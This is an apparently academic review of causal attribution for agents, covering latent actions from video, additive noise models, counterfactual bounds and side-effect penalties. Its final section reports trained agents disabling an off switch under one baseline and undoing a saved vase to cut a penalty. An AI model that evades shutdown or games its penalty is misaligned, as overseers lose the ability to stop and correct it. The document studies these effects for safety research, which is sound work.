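Lachapelle's theorem assumes that the action fully determines the next frame. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) considers random transitions and gives the example of a video in which a television changes channels. The channels may change because someone off camera is using a remote control, or because the television is broken.

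Suppose channels 1 and 2 each follow a certain frame half the time, and an unseen viewer presses each of two buttons half the time. Several explanations fit:

| Chance of channel 1 after first button | Chance of channel 1 after second button | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 50% | 50% | None |

Schur uses the numbers in the first two rows to prove that one mixture of next states doesn't determine the actions' effects. The third row describes the broken television. More video of the same viewer can't distinguish the three cases.

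Schur's solution is to record who appears in each video. If demonstrator e takes action a with probability π_e(a | o) after observation o, then

p(o′ | o, e) = Σ π_e(a | o) p(o′ | o, a),

where the sum runs over the actions. The policies differ between people, but the effects of the actions don't. Identity therefore works somewhat like the harbour lottery that locked the boat's motor, as a source of variation that reaches the outcome only through the action.

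Suppose channel 1 comes next 90% of the time when Ann is watching and 20% of the time when Ben is. One possible explanation is that the first button leads to channel 1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and that Ann always presses the first and Ben the second. Another is that the first button always leads to channel 1 and the second never does, and that Ann presses the first 90% of the time and Ben 20%. Schur selects the explanation with the smallest volume, det(TᵀT), where each column of T is the distribution of next states after one action. With two buttons and two channels, this is the squared difference between the buttons' probabilities of leading to channel 1. Schur selects the first explanation because its volume is (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49, while the second's is 1.

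That choice is correct if the demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered" and the actions' effects are linearly independent. With two actions, the scattering condition is severe. In every state, one demonstrator must always take the first action and another must always take the second. With three actions, no demonstrator has to be that consistent. Six demonstrators would be enough if each chose one action 75% of the time and another 25%, and together they covered all six ordered pairs. But in every state, each action must still have some demonstrators who never take it.

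If the condition fails, the method can understate what the agent does. If the buttons had worked perfectly, the estimated effect would have been 70 points instead of 100. An auditor can still use the estimate of 70 as a lower bound, because two viewers' results can't differ by more than the buttons' effects do.

The theorem first recovers the effects separately in each state but leaves the names of the actions undetermined, so "left" and "right" could again swap between states. Schur rules this out much as Lachapelle does. If the effects vary continuously with the state, no two actions have the same effect in any state, and the states form a connected set, then one naming applies everywhere. In principle, labeling the actions in a single state is then enough to fix the names. If the states fall into separate regions, each region needs its own labels.

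The assumption that seems most likely to fail is that a person's identity affects the next frame only through the action. If Ben owns a faulty television, the method will attribute its faults to his choices. People who upload videos usually differ in their rooms, cameras and equipment as well as their behaviour. Schur proposes a training objective for neural networks but reports no experiments, so we don't know how much these differences matter in practice.

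### Camera motion and moving backgrounds

A code has to describe every change that the predictor can't work out from the first frame, including camera shake and passing cars. Zhang and colleagues write the next observation in their linear model as o′ = o + q + ε, where q is the change caused by the agent and ε is everything else. If neither is correlated with the current observation, training reduces to principal component analysis of q + ε, so the code records whichever changes vary most. For example, suppose a robot and the traffic move in perpendicular directions, with standard deviations of 1 pixel for the robot and 2 for the traffic. A one-number code will then record the traffic's movement.

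In the simulations, eight numbers described the agent's action and eight more described the actions of others. When the others' effects had half the standard deviation of the agent's, an eight-number code captured the agent's action. When the others' effects had twice the standard deviation of the agent's, the code captured the others' actions first, and no code size excluded them.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with nonlinear networks. In one test, a square followed a set path through the top three rows of a small grid while the pixels in the bottom row flickered at random. The first frame was enough to predict the square's next move, so the network could use the code for the flicker. As the flicker got stronger, more of it ended up in the code.

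Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, argue that there is no general way to recover the true action from video without action labels, because different combinations of an action and an outside influence can produce the same change, and different physical changes can produce the same image. They therefore try to summarize all the visible changes and use labels to find the action in that summary. Their method first divides the difference between two frames into 196 patches and matches each patch to one of 16 to 128 learned patterns of motion. A second stage combines these patterns with the current frame into a code of 256 numbers. The better of their two versions predicts image features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, instead of pixels.

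They tested it on two simulated running tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, which adds background videos, camera shake and colour changes. For each task they learned codes from 1,000 trajectories without labels, trained a policy to predict the codes, and then trained a decoder on a few labelled trajectories. These are the average rewards with 16 motion patterns, compared with LAPO at the same code size:

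| Labelled trajectories | Cheetah, Nam and colleagues | Cheetah, LAPO | Walker, Nam and colleagues | Walker, LAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.7 | 26.2 |
| 32 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 28.7 | 23.9 |
| 64 | 55.7 | 12.6 | 32.6 | 25.6 |
| 128 | 60.7 | 14.7 | 33.9 | 25.1 |

On the cheetah task, the new method scored much higher than LAPO, but its lead over FLAM, which gives each part of the scene its own code, was small. With 32 labelled trajectories, the new method scored 43.8 at its best number of patterns and FLAM scored 40.5, both with standard deviations of about 27. On the walker task, a smaller version of LAPO did as well as the new method with 32 labelled trajectories.

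All of these rewards are also very low. In an earlier experiment on the same two tasks with distractors, policies trained on fully labelled data earned 823 and 749. The rewards are probably on the same scale, because Nam and colleagues collected their data with that experiment's expert policies. If so, even 128 labelled trajectories recovered less than 8% of the possible performance.

### How many labels it takes

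Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) ran that earlier experiment, described in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, on four tasks with 5,000 trajectories each and 60 background videos. They first improved LAPO without labels, mainly by letting the encoder compare frames up to ten steps apart, predicting learned features instead of pixels, and enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A linear function could then recover the true action from the code with about an eighth of the previous error. The resulting policies performed up to twice as well as LAPO's, but only slightly better than policies trained on the few labelled trajectories alone.

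Labels helped much more when Nikulin and colleagues also used them while learning the codes, by requiring a linear function of the code to predict the known actions. With 128 labelled trajectories, about 2.5% of the data, the policies reached 44% of the performance of policies trained on fully labelled data. The unsupervised version used the same labels only at the end, to translate the finished codes into actions. Nam and colleagues also used their labels only at the end, which may partly explain their low rewards, although they also had less video.

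In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulation, labelling 1% of the data was enough to make the code track the agent's action more than a stronger background. This figure is probably optimistic for real video, because the simulated dynamics were exactly additive and the theoretical argument assumes that the agent and the background change the observation in perpendicular directions.

None of these scores shows that the code *excludes* the background. A code of 8,192 numbers can contain the action and a great deal else, which is fine for recovering the action but useless for a split that treats the whole code as the agent's doing. Lee and colleagues prove a bound that concerns this directly. Let z and z̃ be the codes for the same movement in front of two different backgrounds, and let W be the linear map that predicts the action from the code. Then

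E‖W(z − z̃)‖² ≤ 6L,

where L is the average squared error in predicting the true action. Accurate action prediction therefore forces the two codes to agree, but only in the directions that W uses. If the action consists of six numbers and the code of 8,192, almost all directions remain free to store the background. A short code is safer, and labels make it more practical: when Nikulin and colleagues cut the code to 64 numbers, performance fell by 16% with labels during training and by 63% without them.

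Paired videos can partly replace labels. In another method that Lee and colleagues analyse, the encoder sees a movement in front of one background, and the predictor must predict the same movement in front of another. Information about the first background therefore doesn't help the predictor unless the two backgrounds change together. In the flickering grid, this method kept the flicker out of the code about as well as action labels did.

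Another possibility is to look only at the part of the scene that the background doesn't affect. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu and colleagues apply conditions like Lachapelle's to a subset of the state variables, such as those that describe the robot, and identify the action, up to a relabelling, from how those variables change. This requires first separating those variables from the rest, which their proof does by assuming mechanism sparsity.

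For internet video, action labels from the agent shown may be hard to get. Nikulin and colleagues tried learning codes from unlabelled video of three of their simulated bodies, with labels only from the fourth. Using labels during training again improved the codes, but the final policies did no better than ones trained from scratch on the fourth body's labelled data alone.

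## One observed transition: additive noise models and what would have happened otherwise

Suppose the log records every action, and a transition model perfectly predicts what each action does on average. An investigation is usually about a single event, though, such as a boat entering a swimming area yesterday afternoon. To work out where that boat would have gone with its motor off, we need to know what the wind and waves did in that minute, but the model gives only their usual distribution.

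Additive noise models offer a way to find out. They assume that

s′ = f(s, a) + n,

where f(s, a) is the average next state and n is a disturbance that is independent of the state and the action. Statisticians also use these models for a different purpose, which is to work out which of two variables causes the other.

### Telling cause from effect without an experiment

Suppose x and n are independent coin flips, each −1 or 1, and y = x + n. The best prediction of y from x is x, and the error is −1 or 1 with equal probability, whatever x is. The best prediction of x from y is y/2. This is right if y is 2 or −2, but too high or too low by 1 if y is 0. The error in predicting x therefore depends on y, so no additive noise model fits from y to x. If we assume that one variable causes the other through an additive noise model, we can conclude that x causes y.

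The test checks whether the errors are independent of the supposed cause, not how large they are. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) points out that a regression in the wrong direction can still predict accurately.

The method fails if the relation is linear and everything is Gaussian. If x and n are standard Gaussian variables, the backward error is x − y/2 = (x − n)/2, which is uncorrelated with y = x + n. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the backward model fits as well as the forward one.

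Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, showed that the causal direction can usually be identified when the function is nonlinear, even with Gaussian noise. Their theorem assumes smooth, positive probability densities. For nearly any given function and noise distribution, the distributions of x that also allow a backward model form a family of at most three dimensions within an infinite-dimensional space. If x and the noise are both Gaussian, a backward model exists only if the function is linear.

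Other exceptions exist, but they are rare. In one, y = −x + n, where x and n both follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) cites a proof that every exception belongs to one of five classes. None of the classes allows a function that gives the same output for two different inputs, so such a function always reveals the direction.

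Hoyer and colleagues tried the test on eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. It did not reject the model in which an eruption's length determines the wait until the next one (p = 0.5), but it rejected the reverse model (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹). When they instead paired each wait with the eruption that followed it, the test rejected the additive noise model in both directions.

Two extensions allow other kinds of noise:

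- **Post-nonlinear models** have the form y = g(f(x) + n), where g is invertible. For example, g could be the distortion of a sensor. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2008), in *Distinguishing Causes from Effects using Nonlinear Acyclic Causal Models*, proposed them, and they later worked out when the direction is identifiable.
- **Location-scale models** have the form y = f(x) + g(x)n, where g is positive, so the cause can change the size of the noise. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, proved that the direction is identifiable apart from some "pathological cases".

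The result also depends on how a method compares the two directions. A method that compares how well Gaussian models fit can prefer the wrong direction when the relation is linear and the noise isn't Gaussian, according to *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022).

### What time order already settles

We rarely need this method to tell cause from effect in a transition model, because the state and action come before the next state. The order of the geyser's eruptions was also known, so that experiment only tested the method.

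The direction result can help when one variable affects another within a single time step. Suppose a log records the speeds of a delivery robot and a nearby car once a minute, and both slow down in the same minute. The order of the rows doesn't show which reacted to the other. An auditor could predict the car's speed from the previous state, the action and the robot's new speed, and check whether the errors are independent of all three. The auditor would then repeat the test with the roles of the robot and the car swapped.

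This test can mislead if both vehicles reacted to a traffic light that the log omits, or if each reacted to the other. Recording their speeds every second would be better.

When the direction is known, the independence test can also check the additive noise model. If the errors depend on the state or action, the model is wrong, and we shouldn't use it to reconstruct a single event.

### Recovering the disturbance

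The boat's transition model predicts that it will move 10 metres in the next minute with its motor on and 7 metres with it off. The motor is on, and the boat moves 12 metres. With an additive noise model, we can calculate what would have happened with the motor off:

disturbance: 12 − 10 = 2

counterfactual: 7 + 2 = 9

contribution of the action: 12 − 9 = 3

The contribution equals the difference between the two predictions, 10 − 7, because the disturbance cancels. With additive noise, the action therefore contributes the same amount in every event that starts from the same state.

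We still need the disturbance if the harm depends on a threshold. Suppose the swimming area begins 11 metres from where the boat started. The average predictions are 10 metres with the motor on and 7 with it off, both outside the area. Once we include the disturbance, the boat reaches 12 metres with the motor on, which is inside the area, but only 9 with it off.

If the action changes the size of the disturbance, the model becomes s′ = f(s, a) + σ(a)n, the form that A-JEPA uses for its learned coordinates. Suppose σ is 2 metres with the motor on, because the motor surges, and 0.5 metres with it off. The observed 12 metres is 2 metres above the prediction, so n = 1. With the motor off, the same n would have added 0.5 metres, and the boat would have moved 7.5 metres. The action therefore contributed 4.5 metres this time, although its average effect is still 3 metres.

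The post-nonlinear version suits disturbances that multiply the outcome. In the earlier example, algae typically grew to 180 grams with fertiliser and 120 grams without. If good weather raises the fertilised total by 10% to 198 grams, it would also have raised the unfertilised total by 10%, to 132 grams, so the fertiliser contributed 66 grams instead of the usual 60.

With enough data, we can choose between these versions because they predict different spreads. If the weather multiplies growth, for example, fertilised totals vary more than unfertilised ones.

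### A change of sign that no experiment can detect

Suppose the boat's disturbances are symmetric, so that +2 is as likely as −2. Now consider a second model in which a disturbance that helps the boat when its motor is on holds it back when its motor is off:

motor on: s′ = 10 + n

motor off: s′ = 7 − n

Because −n has the same distribution as n, both models predict the same distribution of movements for each motor setting, so no experiment that sets the motor and records the movement could distinguish them, however often it was repeated. The errors are also independent of the action in both models, so the independence test accepts both.

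For yesterday's boat, the disturbance is still 2, but the counterfactual is now 7 − 2 = 5 metres, and the action contributed 12 − 5 = 7 metres.

In the two-lamp example from the section on controllable variables, the second lamp is on half the time, whether the agent makes it copy the first lamp or do the opposite. If the log omits the first lamp, the agent's choice seems to make no difference, but in every event the other choice would have given the opposite result.

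Other models fall between the two boat models. Suppose the disturbances with the motor on and off are Gaussian, with the same variance and correlation r. Given a disturbance of 2 with the motor on, the average disturbance with the motor off is 2r.

| Correlation r | Average counterfactual | Average contribution in this event | Average contribution over all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
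| 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| −1 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Experiments measure the last column, which is the same for every r, but they can't determine r itself because the boat can't make the same trip with its motor both on and off.

Symmetry simplifies the arithmetic but isn't essential. If the disturbances were skewed, changing their sign would change the distribution, and an experiment could detect that. But we could still pair the highest percentile of movements when the motor is on with the lowest percentile when it is off, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. This reverses the rank order of the disturbances between the two cases without changing either distribution.

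### Monotonicity and bijectivity

The usual way to exclude such reversals is to assume monotonicity, which for the boat means that a larger disturbance gives a larger movement whatever the motor setting. An outcome then keeps its percentile when we change the action. If 12 metres is at the 84th percentile with the motor on, the counterfactual movement is the 84th percentile with the motor off. That percentile is 9 metres in the additive model and 7.5 metres in the model where the motor changes the size of the disturbance. Monotonicity excludes the model with the sign change, because in that model a larger disturbance reduces the movement when the motor is off.

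A weaker assumption is bijectivity, meaning that for each state and action, every possible outcome comes from exactly one disturbance. This lets us calculate the disturbance from the outcome, but bijectivity alone doesn't rule out the sign change, because 7 − n is also a one-to-one function of n.

Bijectivity does exclude it if the throttle can be set anywhere between off and full and the movement changes continuously with both the throttle and the disturbance. If the larger of two disturbances gave the larger movement at full throttle but the smaller movement with the motor off, then at some setting in between both disturbances would give the same movement, which bijectivity forbids. This argument doesn't work for a motor that can only be on or off.

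Monotonicity is easy to state when the action and the outcome each have two values. Suppose a vase falls off a shaky shelf 50% of the time if a robot dusts it and 30% of the time if the robot leaves it alone. Monotonicity then means that dusting never prevents a fall that would otherwise have happened. If the robot dusted the vase and it fell, the probability that it would have fallen anyway is 30/50 = 60%, so the probability that the dusting was necessary for the fall is 40%.

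Without assuming monotonicity, the vases that fall when left alone could be completely different from those that fall when dusted, so the probability that the dusting was necessary for the fall could be anything from 40% to 100%. Assuming monotonicity gives 40% in this example, and an auditor should disclose that this is the value most favourable to the robot.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes monotonicity as plausible but "untestable". Data can sometimes refute a stronger version, such as the claim that dusting never saves a vase. If dusted vases fall less often than others on humid days, that claim is false. If dusting increases the risk on every kind of day, the claim could still be either true or false.

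Recording the source of the disturbance would help more. If the log includes the first lamp, we can see whether the second one copies or opposes it. With a record of wind and waves, we could check whether the same gust affects the boat in opposite ways with the motor on and off. The problem remains if the unexplained disturbance is large, but a small one can't change the counterfactual much.

### Reordering four outcomes

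Percentiles require an order, and many outcomes don't have one. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the alternative action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

To simulate a transition, we can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible next state, each as long as that state's probability, and draw a random number U between 0 and 1. The next state is the one whose segment contains U. We use the same U for both actions, so U is the disturbance.

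Suppose the actual action led to state 2. If we arrange the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then U must be between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, state 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and state 3 covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the alternative action would have led to state 3.

If we arrange the states in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, U is still between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that part of the line belongs to state 4, so the counterfactual is state 4. Both arrangements give the same probabilities for both actions, so no data can distinguish between them.

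A similar problem affects the search for causal direction. Ni explains that any table of two categorical variables can be generated in either direction if we don't restrict the functions or the noise. As Oberst and Sontag point out, an assumption that identifies direction changes what the data should look like, so data can count against it. Assumptions about counterfactuals can't be tested this way, because they choose between models that agree on all observations and experiments.

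### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag find the first arrangement unintuitive because the outcome moves from state 2 to state 3 even though the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude this. If the observed outcome was i, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i.

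In the example, the alternative action multiplies the probability of state 2 by 1, of state 3 by 0.83 and of state 4 by 2.5, so the counterfactual state must be 2 or 4. When the action and outcome are both binary, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

Stability alone doesn't determine how likely each of the remaining states is, so Oberst and Sontag choose a specific mechanism that satisfies it. The Gumbel-max model gives every possible next state j a score,

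log p_j + g_j,

where p_j is its probability and g_j is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score becomes the next state. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly, for any discrete distribution.

The numbers g_j are the disturbance. To find a counterfactual, a program can draw many sets of these numbers and keep only those for which the actual action leads to the observed state. For each remaining set, it replaces the actual action's probabilities with those of the alternative action, leaves the g_j unchanged, and records the resulting state. In the four-state example, a direct calculation gives state 2 a probability of 77% and state 4 a probability of 23%.

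In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) apply this calculation at each step of an observed episode. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) apply it to text, asking what a given sentence would have been if someone had modified the language model before it produced the sentence.

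### Objections to Gumbel-max

The main objection is that nothing in the data supports this mechanism over the others, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice mainly as "an appeal to precedent", because researchers have long used similar models of human choice. That precedent makes the model convenient but gives no reason to believe that a river or a patient works that way.

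Language models are an easier case, because their randomness comes from a program. If engineers record the random numbers and know how the program uses them, they can rerun the program with the same numbers and a different model, and see the counterfactual directly. The same is true of a simulator.

Counterfactual stability can also be false. In the lamp example, both choices give the second lamp a 50% chance of being on. If the lamp was on, stability implies that it would also have been on under the other choice, but in fact it would have been off.

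Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example where stability holds but they still find the Gumbel-max result unreasonable. The observed transition led to state 1, which had a probability of 40%, while states 0 and 2 had 30% each. The counterfactual starts from a different state, which leads to state 0 with a probability of 40% and to state 2 with 60%. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the observed transition and neither occurred, so Lally and colleagues argue that the observation shouldn't favour either. Gumbel-max changes the counterfactual probabilities to 35% for state 0 and 65% for state 2.

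States 0 and 2 both lost to state 1, so their random numbers are less likely to be very high than before. This lowers state 0's chance of winning more than state 2's, because state 0 has a lower probability at the new starting point and needs a higher number to win.

Lally and colleagues therefore add a condition called counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity described earlier. Compared with its ordinary probability under the alternative action, an outcome that occurred can't become less likely in the counterfactual, and one that was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely. This gives 40% and 60% in their example. The lamp violates this condition too, because its probability of being on falls from 50% to zero.

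A counterfactual also inherits any errors in the transition model. Oberst and Sontag showed this with simulated sepsis patients. They trained a treatment policy on 1,000 patient records from which they had removed glucose levels and diabetes. The policy was worse than the original doctors' policy, but standard evaluation methods rated it better. In 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the Gumbel-max counterfactuals, would most likely have survived under the new policy. When Oberst and Sontag looked at one of these patients, they found that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The method was useful here because it directed attention to suspicious cases, but an auditor who took the counterfactuals at face value would have concluded that the doctors' choices had caused those deaths.

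### Bounds that hold for every mechanism

We can avoid choosing a mechanism by calculating the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities that any mechanism allows. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome under the actual action, and let q be the probability of some outcome under the alternative.

The disturbances that lead to the observed outcome make up a share p of all disturbances. Those that would lead to the other outcome under the alternative action make up a share q. The two groups can't overlap by more than the smaller of p and q, and if p + q is greater than 1, they must overlap by at least p + q − 1. Dividing the overlap by p gives the bounds on the counterfactual probability:

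lowest: max(0, (p + q − 1)/p)

highest: min(1, q/p)

If p and q are both 90%, the counterfactual probability is between 89% and 100%. If both are 40%, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The bounds are therefore most useful when each action has a fairly predictable result.

They can also be useful when the question is broad. Suppose the boat's disturbances are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The boat then enters the swimming area in 31% of minutes with its motor on and in 2.3% with it off. Of the minutes when it enters with its motor on, it would have entered anyway in at most 2.3/31, or about 7%. An auditor can conclude that the motor was probably necessary without choosing between the counterfactuals of 9 and 5 metres.

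Describing the outcome in more detail widens these bounds. If we ask only about minutes in which the boat moved between 11.9 and 12.1 metres, p is about 2.42% and q is about 2.28%, so the upper bound rises to 94%. Under some possible mechanisms, nearly all of those minutes would be unusual ones in which the boat would have entered the area even with its motor off.

In a paper first released in February 2025, Lally and colleagues prove that these bounds are exact for transition models with discrete states and no hidden causes that influence both the action and the outcome. The formulas make it unnecessary to search over all possible mechanisms, as an earlier method did. In these mechanisms, each value of the disturbance specifies the next state for every combination of state and action, so four states and two actions give 4⁸ = 65,536 possible values.

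Lally and colleagues also derive formulas that include counterfactual stability and their own monotonicity condition. For the four-state example, where state 2 occurred, the results are:

| Counterfactual state | No assumptions | Stability | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 50–100% | 77% |
| 3 | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
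| 4 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–50% | 23% |

They then measured the average width of the bounds in several simulated tasks. A width of 1 would mean the counterfactual probability is completely unknown. In GridWorld, an agent moves across a grid with a dangerous square, and its moves are less reliable when p is lower.

| Task | No assumptions | Stability | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
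| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

The predictability of the task matters much more than the assumptions. Lally and colleagues take the small differences within each row as a sign that their assumptions aren't too restrictive. But these averages can understate the assumptions' effect, because they leave out transitions whose upper bound is zero. In the four-state example, stability excludes state 3, but the average width of the remaining bounds is still 1.

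The averages also cover counterfactual starting states that have little to do with the observed one. If the two starting points can't lead to any of the same next states, the assumptions have no effect. An auditor usually asks about a different action in the same state, where the possible outcomes are more likely to overlap. The widths for that question could therefore differ from those in the table.

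### What the experiments test

Lally and colleagues first checked whether their counterfactuals were right on average. They took episodes from a poor policy in the less reliable GridWorld, calculated what a better policy would have earned in each one, and averaged the results. Their bounds contained the better policy's true reward, and Gumbel-max came close to it.

Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual rewards, averaged over observed episodes, equal the expected reward of the new policy. This is a good check of the calculations, but it doesn't support Gumbel-max as a description of single events, because the proof works for any mechanism that matches the transition probabilities. Similarly, the boat's average contribution was 3 for every value of r.

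Another experiment measured how much reward a policy can lose by assuming the wrong mechanism. For each of 100 observed episodes, Lally and colleagues found the policy that would have been best according to Gumbel-max and the policy with the best guaranteed result under the bounds. They then evaluated both under the least favourable mechanism that the bounds allowed. In Frozen Lake, the average reward was 37.3 for the policy based on the bounds and 2.6 for the Gumbel-max policy. In the less reliable GridWorld, the averages were −81 and −230, respectively.

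The policy based on the bounds was designed to do well in the worst case, so it was guaranteed to win. The size of the difference is more informative because it shows how much advice based on Gumbel-max can depend on an assumption nobody can check.

### Adding uncertainty about the probabilities

The bounds so far assume that the transition probabilities are known, but an auditor has to estimate them from data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the formulas to probabilities known only to lie within a range.

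Suppose two actions never lead to the same states, and we estimate that p and q are each between 85% and 95%. The counterfactual probability is lowest when both are 85%, which gives (0.85 + 0.85 − 1)/0.85 = 82%. The minimum was 89% when p and q were both exactly 90%. The new bounds allow for estimation error because they hold for every mechanism and every p and q in that range.

To test the method, the researchers estimated transition probabilities for the more reliable GridWorld from different numbers of simulated episodes. They then calculated bounds on what the best policy would have earned in 100 episodes generated by a worse policy. Its true expected reward was 333.

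| Episodes used for the estimates | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data narrows the bounds, but they are still 138 wide even when the probabilities are known exactly. Most of the uncertainty in this task therefore comes from not knowing the mechanism, even though the bounds already assume stability and counterfactual monotonicity.

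Using estimated instead of exact probabilities made little difference to which policy the method recommended. With 100,000 episodes, the recommended policy's average reward under the worst mechanism was 283 in this GridWorld, the same as with exact probabilities. The Gumbel-max policy averaged 227. Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many actions would have had to change to reach a given reward.

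In these experiments, the auditor already knows which transitions are possible and has to estimate only their probabilities. Lally and colleagues leave continuous states and unrecorded causes for future work. Their method therefore can't yet handle the skipper's log, where an unrecorded headwind affected both the throttle and the boat's movement.

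## Penalising side effects: choosing what would have happened without the agent

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, so some researchers subtract a penalty for whatever the robot changes. To do this, they have to separate the robot's changes from those that would have happened without it.

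Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step the reward

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b),

where s′ is the state it has reached, b is a baseline state that stands for what would have happened without it, d measures how far s′ is from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. If b is the null-action prediction and d is ordinary distance, the penalty is the size of the action part. The weight lets necessary changes through. An agent that makes an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward is worth more than the penalty, but walking around the vase costs it only a little time.

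Their own measure, relative reachability, penalises lost options. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent is already at state x, and lower the more steps it needs to get there from s. The measure is the average over all states x of

max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0).

Breaking a vase makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable. An alternative measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it penalises breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

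### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

The starting-state baseline is the state the agent began in. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken only null actions since then. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from work by Turner and colleagues, is the state the world would be in if the agent had replaced just its latest action with the null action.

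Two small grid worlds show the difference. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry diner while the agent heads for a goal square. The agent can reach the goal equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. In the other, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. With discounted relative reachability, the trained agents did the following:

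| Baseline | Environment's own change | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | None | Takes it from the diner | Saves it |
| Inaction | Everything that would have happened since the start | Leaves it | Saves it, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Whatever would have happened in the latest step | Leaves it | Saves it |

The starting-state baseline treats the diner's meal as a change to prevent. It is the boat rule that assigns everything to the agent.

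Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce the penalty by letting the vase break. Versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this, because the agent can always put the vase back. The stepwise baseline penalises each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later.

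The inaction baseline had another problem in a test with an off switch. Agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted both lost and gained options.

### Two effects of 1 that make 3

The stepwise baseline is a poor record of what the agent has done. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and doubles at each step, and the agent can add an amount a, so that x′ = 2x + a. The agent chooses a = 1 twice.

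| Step | Before | After a null action | After a = 1 | Action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The action parts sum to 2, but the agent raised the final value by 3, because x would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4 without it.

The missing 1 comes from the environment doubling the agent's first effect from 1 to 2 in the second step. The stepwise baseline starts that step at 3, a value the agent helped to produce, and counts all of the doubling as the environment's own change. The environment parts therefore sum to 4, although the environment alone would have raised x by only 3.

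If x′ = Ax + a, the agent's total effect after T steps is

A^(T−1) a₁ + A^(T−2) a₂ + … + a_T,

whereas the one-step action parts sum to a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T. The two agree for every sequence of actions only if A = 1, as for the boat. If A is 0.5, two additions of 1 have a total effect of 1.5, and the one-step parts overstate it. If A is 2, a single addition of 1 at the first of ten steps raises the final value by 512, and the one-step record still shows 1.

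### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar problem with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline contains a broken vase too, so the agent is never penalised. They therefore simulate a run of null actions, called an inaction rollout, from both the actual state and the baseline, and compare the two futures.

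This also fixes the arithmetic in the doubling example. If the agent acts once and then does nothing, x ends at 6. If it never acts, x ends at 4, so the first action contributed 2. The second action contributed 7 − 6 = 1, so the two contributions now total 3.

The same method works for any deterministic transition model. Let W_k be the final state if the agent acts as it did for the first k steps and then does nothing. Action k contributes W_k − W_(k−1), and these contributions sum to W_T − W_0 because the intermediate terms cancel. In this example, the values of W are 4, 6 and 7.

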